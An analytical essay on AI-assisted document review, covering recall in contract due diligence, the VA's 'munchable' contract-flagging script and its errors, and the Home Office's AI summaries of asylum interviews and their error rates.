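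In a 2026 trial with about 100 law students, Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested whether getting help from AI makes people learn less. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI early on did not reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles. In the American Arbitration Association's interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, which also covers the risks of letting AI revise legal analysis, Schwarcz explains that the students even did better afterwards without AI. This is evidence against the worry that a reviewer who reads less will lose the ability to judge a summary. However, the students had to understand the legal materials they worked through, while a lawyer who receives a table of clauses may never open most of the contracts.

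*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises two experiments that come closer to document review. In one, four intellectual-property lawyers used a custom model to check dataset licences and saved substantial time, but the researchers did not measure whether accuracy changed. In the other, 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone did not improve speed or quality.

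That result suggests that showing a lawyer where to read can help more than telling her what a document contains. This may not hold in a data room, where the lawyer has no time to open every document, even with highlighting. None of these experiments compared practising lawyers' reviews of a whole data room with and without AI, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

### Where the lawyer's time goes

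A well-directed model now does in an afternoon what took a team of junior lawyers two weeks, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Cross-Border M&A Teaches About the Limits of Legal AI* (2026). The firm adds that the surrounding work remains and moves to the start and end of the process.

Someone first has to tell the system what to look for. Martin and colleagues spent an average of 16 hours writing and testing each model's instructions, about as long as they would have spent briefing human reviewers. LEXI's users have to choose the document types, the questions for each type and the layout of the report. After the agent finishes, lawyers check its findings, deal with contracts that don't fit the playbook and decide how serious each problem is. They do fewer first readings, and more of the contracts they read are difficult.

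Figures from legal departments mostly come from companies with something to sell. In Deloitte's survey of more than 1,100 business leaders, *AI contract life cycle management* (2026), legal respondents estimated that they saved an average of 37% of their time on contract work. Deloitte ran the survey with DocuSign, which sells contract software. In Bloomberg Government's *Generative AI Changes the Contract Game. Not Using It Is Risky* (2026), a manager at the contract-services firm Factor writes that a software company analysed 17,000 contracts in days instead of months. He does not name the company, or say how much time its lawyers spent checking or how many clauses they later found missing.

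Some teams save time by not checking every output. The contract-software vendor Icertis commissioned a survey of 1,000 corporate legal professionals, reported in its *2026 Legal Outlook* (2026). Nearly 10% said human review is already the exception. More than 40% said their organisation's most advanced AI tools complete actions before a person reviews and approves them. Only 23% had a comprehensive written policy on AI agents.

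The survey also asked whether the team would know within 24 hours if an agent acted without the right people involved. While 39% were very confident they could see agents' actions in real time, another 39% expected to notice only afterwards, and 8% said an action could go unnoticed for days or weeks. Icertis sells software meant to close these gaps, so it benefits if they look large. The published summary also does not separate minor tasks done without review, such as filing signed contracts, from important ones, such as approving an unlimited liability.

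### Why it matters which clauses the agent misses

Suppose a company for sale has 2,000 contracts, 120 of which contain a change-of-control clause. An agent with 95% recall finds 114 of these and misses 6. If its precision is also 95%, it flags 120 contracts, including 6 that have no such clause. The report gives the right total even though it misclassifies 12 contracts. A lawyer who opens all 120 flagged contracts will find the 6 false flags but, as with the leases, not the 6 missed clauses.

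The 120 contracts together bring in $100 million a year. If the 6 that the agent missed are small orders worth $3,000 a year each, the buyer has overlooked $18,000 of annual revenue. If one of them is the supply agreement with the largest customer, worth $40 million a year, the buyer may pay for revenue that disappears soon after the sale. Recall is 95% in both cases. Recall weighted by value, which is the value of the contracts found divided by the value of all the contracts with the clause, is 99.98% if the agent missed only small orders and about 60% if it missed the largest customer's agreement.

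If the agent missed clauses at random, the largest contract would have a 5% chance of being among the 6. The real chance may well be higher, because large customers often negotiate their own wording and amend it over the years. Such a contract might treat a new owner as an "assignment" requiring the customer's consent, without using the words "change of control". In Vals AI's tests, some products failed to recognise a clause that lacked its usual name, and the hardest extraction questions required reading several documents together.

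The buyer can limit the damage by having a person read every contract above a certain value in full. Suppose 60 contracts are worth more than $1 million a year. The junior lawyers in Martin and colleagues' study took 56 minutes per contract, so reading these 60 would take 56 hours. If the lawyers find every clause in them, the agent's 6 misses can affect at most $6 million of annual revenue.

The buyer should set this threshold, because the buyer bears the loss. It knows how much revenue could be lost before the purchase stopped being worthwhile, and its lawyers can explain how a low-value contract could cause a large loss. The software vendor knows nothing about the purchase, and a junior lawyer with a deadline has a reason to set the threshold too high. The buyer and its lawyers should agree on the threshold before the agent runs, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick whatever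 value leaves a convenient number of contracts to read.

The contract values should come from the target's accounts, not from the agent, because if text recognition drops a zero from a price, a $4 million contract falls below the threshold and nobody reads it. Value is an imperfect measure of risk. Losing a cheap software licence can stop a factory, and a small contract without a liability cap can cost more than it earned. The buyer also needs a list of contract types that a person reads whatever their value.

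These checks reduce the time saved, but most of it remains. Reading all 2,000 contracts would take about 1,870 hours. With the agent, the lawyers might need 16 hours for instructions, 20 hours for the 120 flags at ten minutes each, 56 hours for the large contracts and 93 hours to read a random sample of 100 unflagged contracts. The total would be 185 hours, a saving of 90%. About 150 of those hours go on reading whole contracts, and a team in a hurry could skip that reading without changing the agent's report. Lawyers in large lawsuits have developed the random sampling method much further.

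### Human reviewers miss clauses too

As supporters of AI review point out, people also miss clauses. The junior lawyers in Martin and colleagues' study missed 15.5% of the issues. At that rate they would miss 18 or 19 of the 120 change-of-control clauses, about three times as many as the agent. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports a 2018 test by the software company LawGeex, in which 20 experienced US lawyers checked five non-disclosure agreements and averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 94% for the software. The weakest lawyer caught 67% of the issues, according to Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018).

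People do worse still on long, repetitive tasks. When Vals AI asked for 40 pieces of information from three credit agreements, the lawyers got 39.2% right and the best product got 61.7%. People also make simple mistakes. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a drafting task that called for a 10% penalty, in which one lawyer wrote 9% and every AI tool wrote the correct figure.

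A buyer who has junior lawyers read everything is therefore not choosing the safe option. But average error rates don't show how the errors are distributed. Ten lawyers who divide up a data room have different weaknesses, so a type of clause that one lawyer tends to misread is a problem in only about a tenth of the contracts. A single agent may misread the same wording wherever it occurs. If the target company used the same unusual template for all its main customers, the agent could miss a clause in all of those contracts.

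A second reader also helps only with the contracts she reads. If a junior lawyer also read all 2,000 contracts, and her misses were independent of the agent's, the two together would miss 15.5% of 5%, or about 0.8% of clauses. They would probably miss somewhat more, because difficult wording is difficult for both. Her reading would take the full 1,870 hours, so it makes sense to reserve double reading for contracts where a missed clause would be expensive.

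### Who answers for a missed clause

Under Formal Opinion 512 (2024) from the American Bar Association, the largest national association of US lawyers, a lawyer who uses generative AI needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and cannot do. The lawyer must also verify its output to an extent that depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies and make sure that staff follow them. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spent, so time saved by the tool should lower the client's bill.

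One of the opinion's examples is close to a data-room review. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. This is sensible, but a small test can mislead her about rare clauses. In the invented purchase, 100 contracts chosen at random would contain about 6 change-of-control clauses. A tool with a recall of only 80% would find all 6 about a quarter of the time, and would then miss 24 of the 120 in the full set. The test set should therefore include many contracts known to contain the clause.

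The association's opinions are advisory, since each state regulates its own lawyers. Texas's ethics committee issued similar guidance in Opinion 705 (2025). In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which concerned invented citations, England's High Court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research.

Vendors usually accept little of the risk. In its December 2024 terms for individual users, OpenAI told them not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice and limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous year, whichever was greater. Business customers can negotiate different terms, but a cap based on a year's fees is common in software contracts and would cover very little of a $40 million loss. A client who loses money because of a missed clause will therefore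 normally seek compensation from the law firm, whose own terms may also limit what it has to pay.

Inside companies, responsibility is less settled. Icertis asked who would be wholly responsible if an agent took a wrong action for a team outside the legal department. Of the respondents, 23% named the team that deployed the agent, 23% named the team that managed it, and 22% said it would depend on the situation. Only 10% expected the legal department to be accountable, although 35% said it is the main owner of the company's rules on using AI.

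## The Veterans Affairs contracts marked for cancellation

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer working for the US government, asked a language model whether the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) needed each of its contracts. That is a harder question than lawyers ask in a company purchase, where they tell the document agent which clauses to find and the buyer decides what to do about them. The VA looks after more than 9 million veterans in 170 hospitals and about 1,200 clinics, and it pays private companies for services from nursing-home care to boiler maintenance. Lavingia wrote a script that marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", his word for contracts the department could cancel.

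The investigative news organisation ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the contracts the code had flagged, showed them to half a dozen AI and procurement experts, and interviewed Lavingia. The VA's inspector general reported on the cancellations in September 2026. There is good evidence about the flags and the cancellations, but much less about how staff used the list of flagged contracts before the cancellations.

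### The cancellations before the tool existed

In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit run by Elon Musk. DOGE representatives, along with VA senior advisers and the General Services Administration (the government's purchasing agency), soon began asking VA officials to end contracts. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) summarises the inspector general's account. On 21 February, officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions, obtain the necessary approvals and report back, all in under 11 hours. A contract action can be a whole contract or a single order under one. Some offices missed the deadline. On 25 February, senior advisers and DOGE representatives told officials to terminate the contracts anyway.

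VA Secretary Doug Collins announced the cuts in a video that day, and the department claimed $2 billion in savings. By the next afternoon it had paused the cuts to review the contracts "line-by-line", according to Federal Times' *VA claims $2B in savings from contract cuts, vows no benefits impact* (2025). ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities* reports that the department began reversing some cancellations that might have affected veterans' care.

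On 3 March, the VA announced 585 cancellations, down from more than 870 on a leaked list. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* gives preparing meeting minutes and PowerPoint slides as examples of the contracted work. The department said the employees responsible for the contracts had taken part in the review. They could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans' care or benefits, as Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* also reports.

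In late February, Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. Lavingia joined DOGE on 17 March, two weeks after the VA announced the 585 cancellations, so his tool cannot have selected those contracts. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025), an article from an investigative journalism network, says AI played a prominent role in choosing contracts to cut. That probably overstates AI's role in the roughly 600 cancellations the VA had acknowledged by then, because most of them seem to predate the tool.

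### A script from the engineer's second day

Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and entrepreneur, and had founded Gumroad, a small online-sales company. He had no formal training in AI and had never worked in government or health care. He finished the first version of the script on 18 March, his second day, using AI to help write the code. He spent the rest of his first week downloading VA contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

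He told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. The VA puts the number of contracts at 76,000. Junior lawyers in Martin and colleagues' study took 56 minutes per contract. At that rate, reading 76,000 contracts would take about 71,000 hours, or more than 400 people working full time for a month. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, including the staff who already managed these contracts, so a manual review was possible in principle but would have taken many people away from other work.

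The script ran each contract through the model twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then labelled the contract munchable or not and gave a reason. Both times, it received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica notes that these opening pages contain little more than summary information, and that OpenAI's models could by then take in more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. ProPublica does not name the version, but the experts it consulted said that such models could not handle complex tasks.

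A contract's later pages often describe the work in detail, so the cut-off left out information before the model summarised anything. A reviewer who saw only the label and the reason would not know that the model had never received the rest of the contract.

### How the prompt defined patient care

The prompt is the written instructions that the model receives with each document. In it, Lavingia told the model to mark anything not "directly supporting patient care". According to GIJN, the prompt sorted contracts into levels. Level 0 contracts, which were safe, covered direct patient care, such as bedside nurses. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. The munchable levels included diversity programmes and anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care.

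Distance from patient care is a poor guide to whether a hospital can do without a contractor's work. The model labelled several contracts for internet service in VA offices "munchable". In one case, the reason given was that the service was several layers away from clinical care and that VA staff could probably provide it themselves. Both statements follow from the prompt's categories, and the prompt did not explain what a hospital uses the internet for. The model also flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system. Lavingia had not told it which contracts the law required or which the department depended on.

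Other parts of the prompt were just as vague. The prompt did not define "core medical/benefits" or a "necessary consultant". One section gave more detail about patient care but left the model to judge which medical equipment was "critical". The model also had to decide whether prices were reasonable without any information about normal prices. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the US Treasury under President Obama, said this is hard even for a person.

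The prompt also listed tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason. ProPublica showed the list to the law professor Cary Coglianese, who said that outside firms do some of this work more cheaply and that moving it in-house could take staff away from patients. Coglianese and Lehr had argued in 2017 that US law leaves agencies room to use machine learning. But Coglianese objected to using an off-the-shelf language model for a judgement that requires knowledge of medicine, management and the labour market. Lavingia agreed that some of these jobs might be better left with contractors, and added that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from hiring people to do them.

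The model returned "not found" for every field of one contract, then marked it as "munchable", meaning that it should be cancelled, because there was no evidence that it involved essential care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. Staff use the lifts to move patients who cannot move themselves.

DOGE staff also revised the prompt after seeing results. Lavingia thought one set of clarifications probably came from a session in which a colleague found the script not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification addressing a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, not ones it had flagged wrongly. The revisions therefore probably raised recall and lowered precision, judged by the DOGE staff's own definition of "munchable". That can be sensible when experts will check every flag carefully,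 but it gives them more wrong flags to find.

### More than a thousand contracts at $34 million each

The script output a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts, though some were worth as little as $35,000. If the figures had been correct, those contracts alone would have been worth more than $37 billion.

ProPublica found that some errors occurred because a document gave more than one amount and the model extracted the wrong one or an unrelated number from the page. Others occurred because the script had an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in public databases such as USAspending, so Lavingia did not need a language model for this step. Lavingia acknowledged the errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

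Sorting the results by value would have revealed the problem within minutes, because more than a thousand identical figures would have appeared together. A reviewer could not use these values to decide which contracts to read first, since a $35,000 contract could appear to deserve as much attention as one worth $34 million.

### What people did between the flag and the cancellation

Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below, and that the VA ended no contract "without human review". He told ProPublica that mistakes were made and that he would never recommend running his code and following its output, which he compared to driving into a lake because a map app gives that route.

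The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the work as a "commonsense precedent". He said department employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before anyone cancelled them. In the 2025 report *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts*, he also said that career staff judged contracts by how closely they supported veterans, and that the department would keep those that directly supported veterans.

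Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision on a contract. Some also said they had little time to defend contracts, and one recalled getting only a few hours. An internal email limited the justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters. Both limits concern lists that DOGE drew up before Lavingia arrived. The same limits may have applied to his list, but nobody has published a record of how long staff had or how much they could write.

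ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts by June 2025. They included maintenance of a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, blood-sample analysis by Columbia University for a VA research project, and tools for measuring and improving nursing care. ProPublica reports that the VA cancelled these three after the tool flagged them. The flags plausibly contributed, but the sequence does not prove it, because the department was also reviewing contracts by other routes. It is unclear what happened to the contracts for internet service and ceiling lifts.

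The inspector general's figures suggest that staff did not simply approve the list. Of the 2,210 contract actions in the review, the VA had terminated 535 and later reinstated 100 of them. Even if all 535 had been on Lavingia's list, they would make up only about a quarter of his 2,000 flags. The real share is probably much lower, because many terminations came before the tool. This estimate is rough, because the inspector general counted contract actions and may have missed some terminations. It still supports the claim by Lavingia and the VA that people made choices after the script had run.

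Staff rejected more cancellations when they had time to review the contracts. The inspector general found that the number of contracts proposed for termination fell as the February reviews continued, although that was also before the tool existed. One of the contracts the VA reinstated was for auditing the invoices of firms that carry out disability examinations. It ended on 25 February, and the VA restored it about six months later.

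### How many contracts the VA cancelled

For more than a year, Congress could not get a reliable list of the cancelled contracts. In June 2025, Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancellations, ProPublica reported. The main counts differ partly because they cover different things.

| Date | Who counted | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | VA | 585 | Cancellations the VA announced |
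| 16 May 2025 | VA | 446 | Contract actions the VA told Congress it had terminated |
| June 2025 | Democratic committee members | 655 | Cancellations between 20 January and 30 May |
| July 2025 | VA | 1,667 | Contracts the VA said it had terminated or was terminating |
| September 2026 | Inspector general | 435 | Contract actions the VA had terminated and not reinstated |

The inspector general found that 78 of the 446 terminations on the May list had never happened, and that the VA had reversed another 11. The July list was much less accurate, because the VA had terminated only 366 of its contract actions and later reinstated 17 of those. Hundreds of the others were supply orders for items such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), from the blog Bureaucracy Times, says these orders had ended on their own. It quotes an official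 who told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended".

The May list also overstated contract values, including one contract worth about $74 million that it listed at more than $21 billion. A VA official attributed the errors to a dashboard that miscalculated the values. Neither Military Times nor Bureaucracy Times connects the errors with Lavingia's script.

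The two sides also disagree about what the VA cancelled. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, asked for the inspector general's review. They wrote that most of the more than 650 contracts in the count appeared to serve veterans directly or support critical operations. Their examples included cancer registries, nursing-home care, and more than 110 contracts for construction and infrastructure. They also said the VA had shown no evidence of planning how to replace the services.

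At a forum on the cuts, Benjamin Ambrose said he had fixed errors between VA systems that stopped veterans from receiving benefits, under a contract that was later cancelled. He said nobody was left at the department to do the work. ProPublica's report on the forum does not say whether Lavingia's tool had flagged that contract.

The VA replied that the cancellations would not harm veterans and would free money for their care. The inspector general's figures fit the VA's description better than the senators', because 375 of the 435 terminated actions (86%) were for consulting services. The figures do not show whether veterans lost anything, since a consultant may do work that a hospital needs. The VA also said it had saved more than $1 billion, but the inspector general's figure of $1.1 billion was the contracts' total value. That total does not show how much the VA had already paid or what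 it cost to end the contracts.

The inspector general concluded that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules, and made no recommendations. Blumenthal and King had asked which contracts the VA had terminated among those Lavingia identified, what instructions he had received and who had approved the code. Neither Military Times nor Bureaucracy Times reports any answers.

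In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the savings DOGE claimed across the government. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that some estimates were incorrect or lacked supporting evidence, but the audit was not about the VA tool. No court appears to have ruled on the tool either.

### Who made the decision

National Law Review's *GAO Finds DOGE’s “Wall of Receipts” Savings Claims Don’t Hold Up* (2026) explains that a federal contractor's rights on termination depend on written notice from a contracting officer, the official with power to bind the government. An agency's announcement alone does not end a contract. Formal authority therefore stayed with VA officials. Lavingia similarly wrote in his diary that DOGE "had no direct authority" and that agency heads made the real decisions, according to the podcast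 Tech Brief's *Inside the DOGE*.

That describes only the last step of the decision. Lavingia's prompt was part of what Fama and Jensen call initiation, because it determined which contracts would be proposed for cancellation. Officials could reject the proposals one at a time, but their list already reflected his view of what a hospital needs. For the contracts he placed at the top, writing the criterion was the most consequential step, and he did it without any knowledge of procurement or health care.

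The VA's leaders had promised to spare contracts that directly supported veterans, so the VA could reply that Lavingia only applied its policy. But almost everyone can agree with that promise because it leaves open what counts as direct support. It could cover only nurses and doctors, or also the company that keeps a hospital's boilers running. Whether the VA keeps hundreds of contracts depends on the reading, just as a firm's list of leases depends on what it means by "early".

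People who knew the work could have written a better criterion, for example by asking what would stop if a contract ended, how soon, and who would do the work instead. Internet service and ceiling lifts would easily meet it. According to Bureaucracy Times, the VA already had a questionnaire that asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans or required specialised skills the department could not hire, but the February deadlines left too little time to use it properly.

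An advantage of Lavingia's approach over an informal decision by managers was that outsiders could read his criterion. He published a version of the script in late March, with Musk's approval, and contractors wrote to him to ask why they might lose their work. If officials had drawn up the list in a meeting, ProPublica might never have discovered how they defined patient care. Publication would have helped more if the VA had asked hospital managers to comment on the prompt before anyone ran it.

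Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May after he talked to a magazine about his work. Department officials still had the list, but no longer had the person who could best explain why a contract was on it.

### Who had to justify a contract

Normally, an official who wants to end a contract early has to give a reason. Once a contract is on a cancellation list, the people who want to keep it have to justify keeping it, even if nobody has checked whether it belongs on the list.

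Before Lavingia's tool existed, the email about the 255-character limit told staff who objected to a termination to go up their chain of command and explain in one sentence why the contract was essential to the health service's legal duties. Showing that the contract was useful, or cheaper than the alternatives, might not have been enough. The limit allowed about 40 words. The ceiling-lift contract's own explanation of why the lifts need maintenance is 190 characters long and would have fitted. A manager defending the contract that fixed errors between benefits systems would have had to explain in the same space what the systems did, what went wrong between them and why nobody else could fix it.

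It can be reasonable to put the burden of justification on those who want to keep a contract. Departments can renew contracts out of habit, and a manager who depends on a contractor has little reason to propose doing without it. Asking her to justify the spending is an ordinary part of budgeting. It works if the list is reasonably accurate and she has enough time and space to answer. Lavingia's list was inaccurate, and the known limits on time and length, which come from the earlier lists, were very tight.

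The arrangement also reversed the roles in Aghion and Tirole's theory, where the person who knows more makes the proposal. At the VA, the proposals came from a script that had received a few pages of each contract, and the people who managed the contracts had to argue against them. If they were busy, on leave or unaware of the list, their knowledge might never reach the person deciding.

Much therefore depends on what happens to a contract when nobody replies. In February, the VA terminated contracts before some offices had finished their reviews, treating a missing answer as consent. Lavingia's model treated missing information about the ceiling lifts in a similar way. If the VA had kept each contract until its manager answered, it would have paid a few more weeks of fees on the contracts it didn't need.

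## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used AI to summarise asylum interviews. The caseworker who decides a claim receives the summary along with the interview transcript. The person claiming asylum does not learn that AI was used and never sees the summary, whereas a contract manager at the VA could learn that her contract was on a list and object.

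The Home Office tested the tool in 2024 and published the results. It has published very little about how well the tool works since every asylum caseworker gained access to it in April 2026. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group that wants the Home Office to stop using the tool, gathered most of the later figures through MPs' questions and freedom-of-information requests.

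### The caseworker's task and the two tools

An asylum applicant has a screening interview and later a much more detailed one, in which they explain why they cannot safely return home. The transcript of the second interview can run to 50 pages or more, and the applicant or their lawyer can have a copy. A caseworker, who may not have conducted the interview, then grants or refuses the claim in writing. An applicant who is refused can normally appeal to a tribunal. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision.

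The caseworker must by law answer two questions, as the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson explain in the Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion dated February 2026. She first decides whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that could lead to persecution, and whether they do fear it. She then decides whether they would be reasonably likely to face persecution if they returned, with nobody to protect them. She must consider every material fact from the interview and from reports on the applicant's country.

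She also has to judge whether the applicant is telling the truth, and her judgment can depend on small details. Suppose a man says early in his interview that the police arrested him in March. An hour later he corrects this to May, explaining that he had confused two calendars. A summary that gives only the first date is wrong, and one that accurately gives both but omits his explanation makes him look unreliable. The barristers cite research showing that language models can neglect the middle of a long text and often miss what a speaker implies.

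Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search, a chat tool, answers caseworkers' questions from the Home Office's own notes on conditions in each country. These notes already condense many reports, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries", as the Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out. According to the group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, though the Home Office has not publicly named the model.

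### The 2024 pilots

The table gives the main figures from the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| When | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
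| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes reviewing transcripts | 37 minutes finding country information |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, so caseworkers must have spent about 72 minutes reviewing each transcript without the tool and about 49 with it. The savings from both tools add up to an hour per case, but the two pilots took place in different offices and nobody measured caseworkers using both tools.

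The Home Office acknowledges that these figures come from offices chosen because they were available, not because they were typical, and that they rely on caseworkers' own reports. As far as the evaluation shows, it did not assign caseworkers to the tool at random. It checked that the two groups in the policy search pilot had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim, but reports no such check for the summaries, so some of the 23 minutes could reflect simpler cases. However, the department told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

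Critics often quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is six caseworkers out of the 26 people who answered the survey. Of the 26, 20 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information. A second survey drew six replies, which the Home Office left out. The samples are too small to settle much.

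To test whether the tool affected decisions, reviewers assessed a sample from each group. The proportion of "sustained" decisions was similar in both, and the reviewers did not link any of the others to the tool. The barristers took this to mean that the two groups reached similar outcomes, which seems to be a misreading. The Home Office describes Calibre, the system it used, as a record of quality assessments, so "sustained" probably means that the reviewer upheld the decision.

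The evaluation does not state the sample size or whether the reviewers compared each decision with the transcript. Even if they had assessed all 429 logged cases, they could easily have missed a fall in quality of several percentage points, because the comparison group had only 95 cases.

### Specialists removed the faulty summaries first

In the pilot, technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker received it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The finding that the tool did not affect decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that specialists had approved.

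The pilot could not measure over-reliance, because that requires testing whether caseworkers accept or reject a wrong summary, and the summaries were mostly sound. A caseworker who relied entirely on the summary might have made decisions as good as those of one who read every page. The Home Office instead asked about over-reliance in its 11 interviews. Nobody interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people often cannot tell what has influenced them.

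Screening was a sensible way to protect the applicants in the pilot, since a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture. The department could have tested the faulty summaries separately, by giving them to caseworkers after the cases had closed and counting how many noticed the errors. It would then have had an idea of how often caseworkers would miss errors once the screening stopped.

The screening also makes the time saving harder to interpret. The 23-minute saving covers only the caseworkers' time, not the specialists'. If long or confused interviews produced most of the faulty summaries, removing those summaries would have left the caseworkers who had the tool with easier transcripts.

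The designers also left source citations out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage behind it. A trial in debt collection has since tested how much citations help. The evaluation recommended fixing the limitations it found before a full rollout. In February 2026 the barristers could find no information on whether the Home Office had done so.

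### The checks since April 2026

Asylum Policy Search reached all caseworkers in July 2025, and Asylum Case Summarisation followed in April 2026. That month, an MP asked how the Home Office kept caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. In *Asylum*, the minister responsible, Alex Norris (2026), answered that the tool was only an aid, that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The checks he described apply to the caseworker's work, whereas in the pilot someone had checked each summary.

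Specialists now check a sample of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter post of 23 October, reports the results from the department's freedom-of-information responses. Between April and July, specialists checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45 (22%), and the other 19 are unaccounted for.

The 19 were probably summaries that the first specialist had flagged but not failed. Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to a second review, and the second reviewers looked at 56. Only 45 had failed, so at least 11 of the 56 were sent for another reason. If all 19 were flagged, 64 summaries needed a second review and 8 had not yet had one. The Home Office has not confirmed this.

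The second reviewers failed 30 of the 56 summaries and cleared the other 26, so specialists in asylum work often disagree about whether a summary is good enough. If the second reviewers' view is final, 30 of the 203 summaries (15%) were unfit for use, or at most 19% if the 8 outstanding ones also fail.

The campaigners compare both rates, 22% and 15%, with the pilot's 9% and conclude that the tool does worse in everyday use, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the true rate were 9%, a random sample of 203 would contain 30 or more failures less than one time in a hundred. But the Home Office has not explained how it chose the sample, and the specialists in the pilot may have used a different standard.

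The current standard is lenient towards omissions. The specialists score each summary on five criteria, but it fails only if they find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, does not by itself fail a summary. A specialist could still find a summary with a large gap useless for orientation, but one that describes most of the claim well and omits a single decisive fact could pass.

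This standard makes sense if the caseworker always reads the whole transcript, because she will find the missing fact there. If she doesn't, the specialists' checks against this standard give applicants little protection.

### How many summaries nobody checked

Illingworth and the Open Rights Group both estimate that specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not published how many summaries there were, so Illingworth multiplied the 17,515 asylum cases that the department handles in an average month by four, which gives about 70,000. That is probably too high, because it exceeds the whole queue of cases awaiting a first decision in September 2025. If caseworkers received 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1%.

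A random sample of 203 summaries is large enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whatever percentage of the total it represents. But sampling does not protect applicants whose summaries are outside the sample. At a failure rate of 15%, caseworkers receive about 150 unfit summaries in every thousand, because nobody removes them first.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if caseworkers had received only 1,000 summaries in that time, far more than seven should have been bad. Perhaps they fix problems without reporting them, or do not notice them. Staff do report errors when reporting is easy and the errors cause them trouble. When the Home Office gave border officers a temporary system for reporting wrong records in another database, they raised more than 6,500 incidents in about five months,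 according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

Asylum Policy Search gets less scrutiny. The pilot asked caseworkers how confident they were instead of measuring its accuracy directly, and two of the 39 who replied (5%) were not confident. In August 2026 the new minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that the department had stopped testing it.

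### Reading every page and still saving time

Ministers say that the summaries save 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes are time spent reading the transcript, so the tool can save them only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. The barristers similarly find it hard to see how a caseworker would save any time if she had to go through all the source material to confirm each summary.

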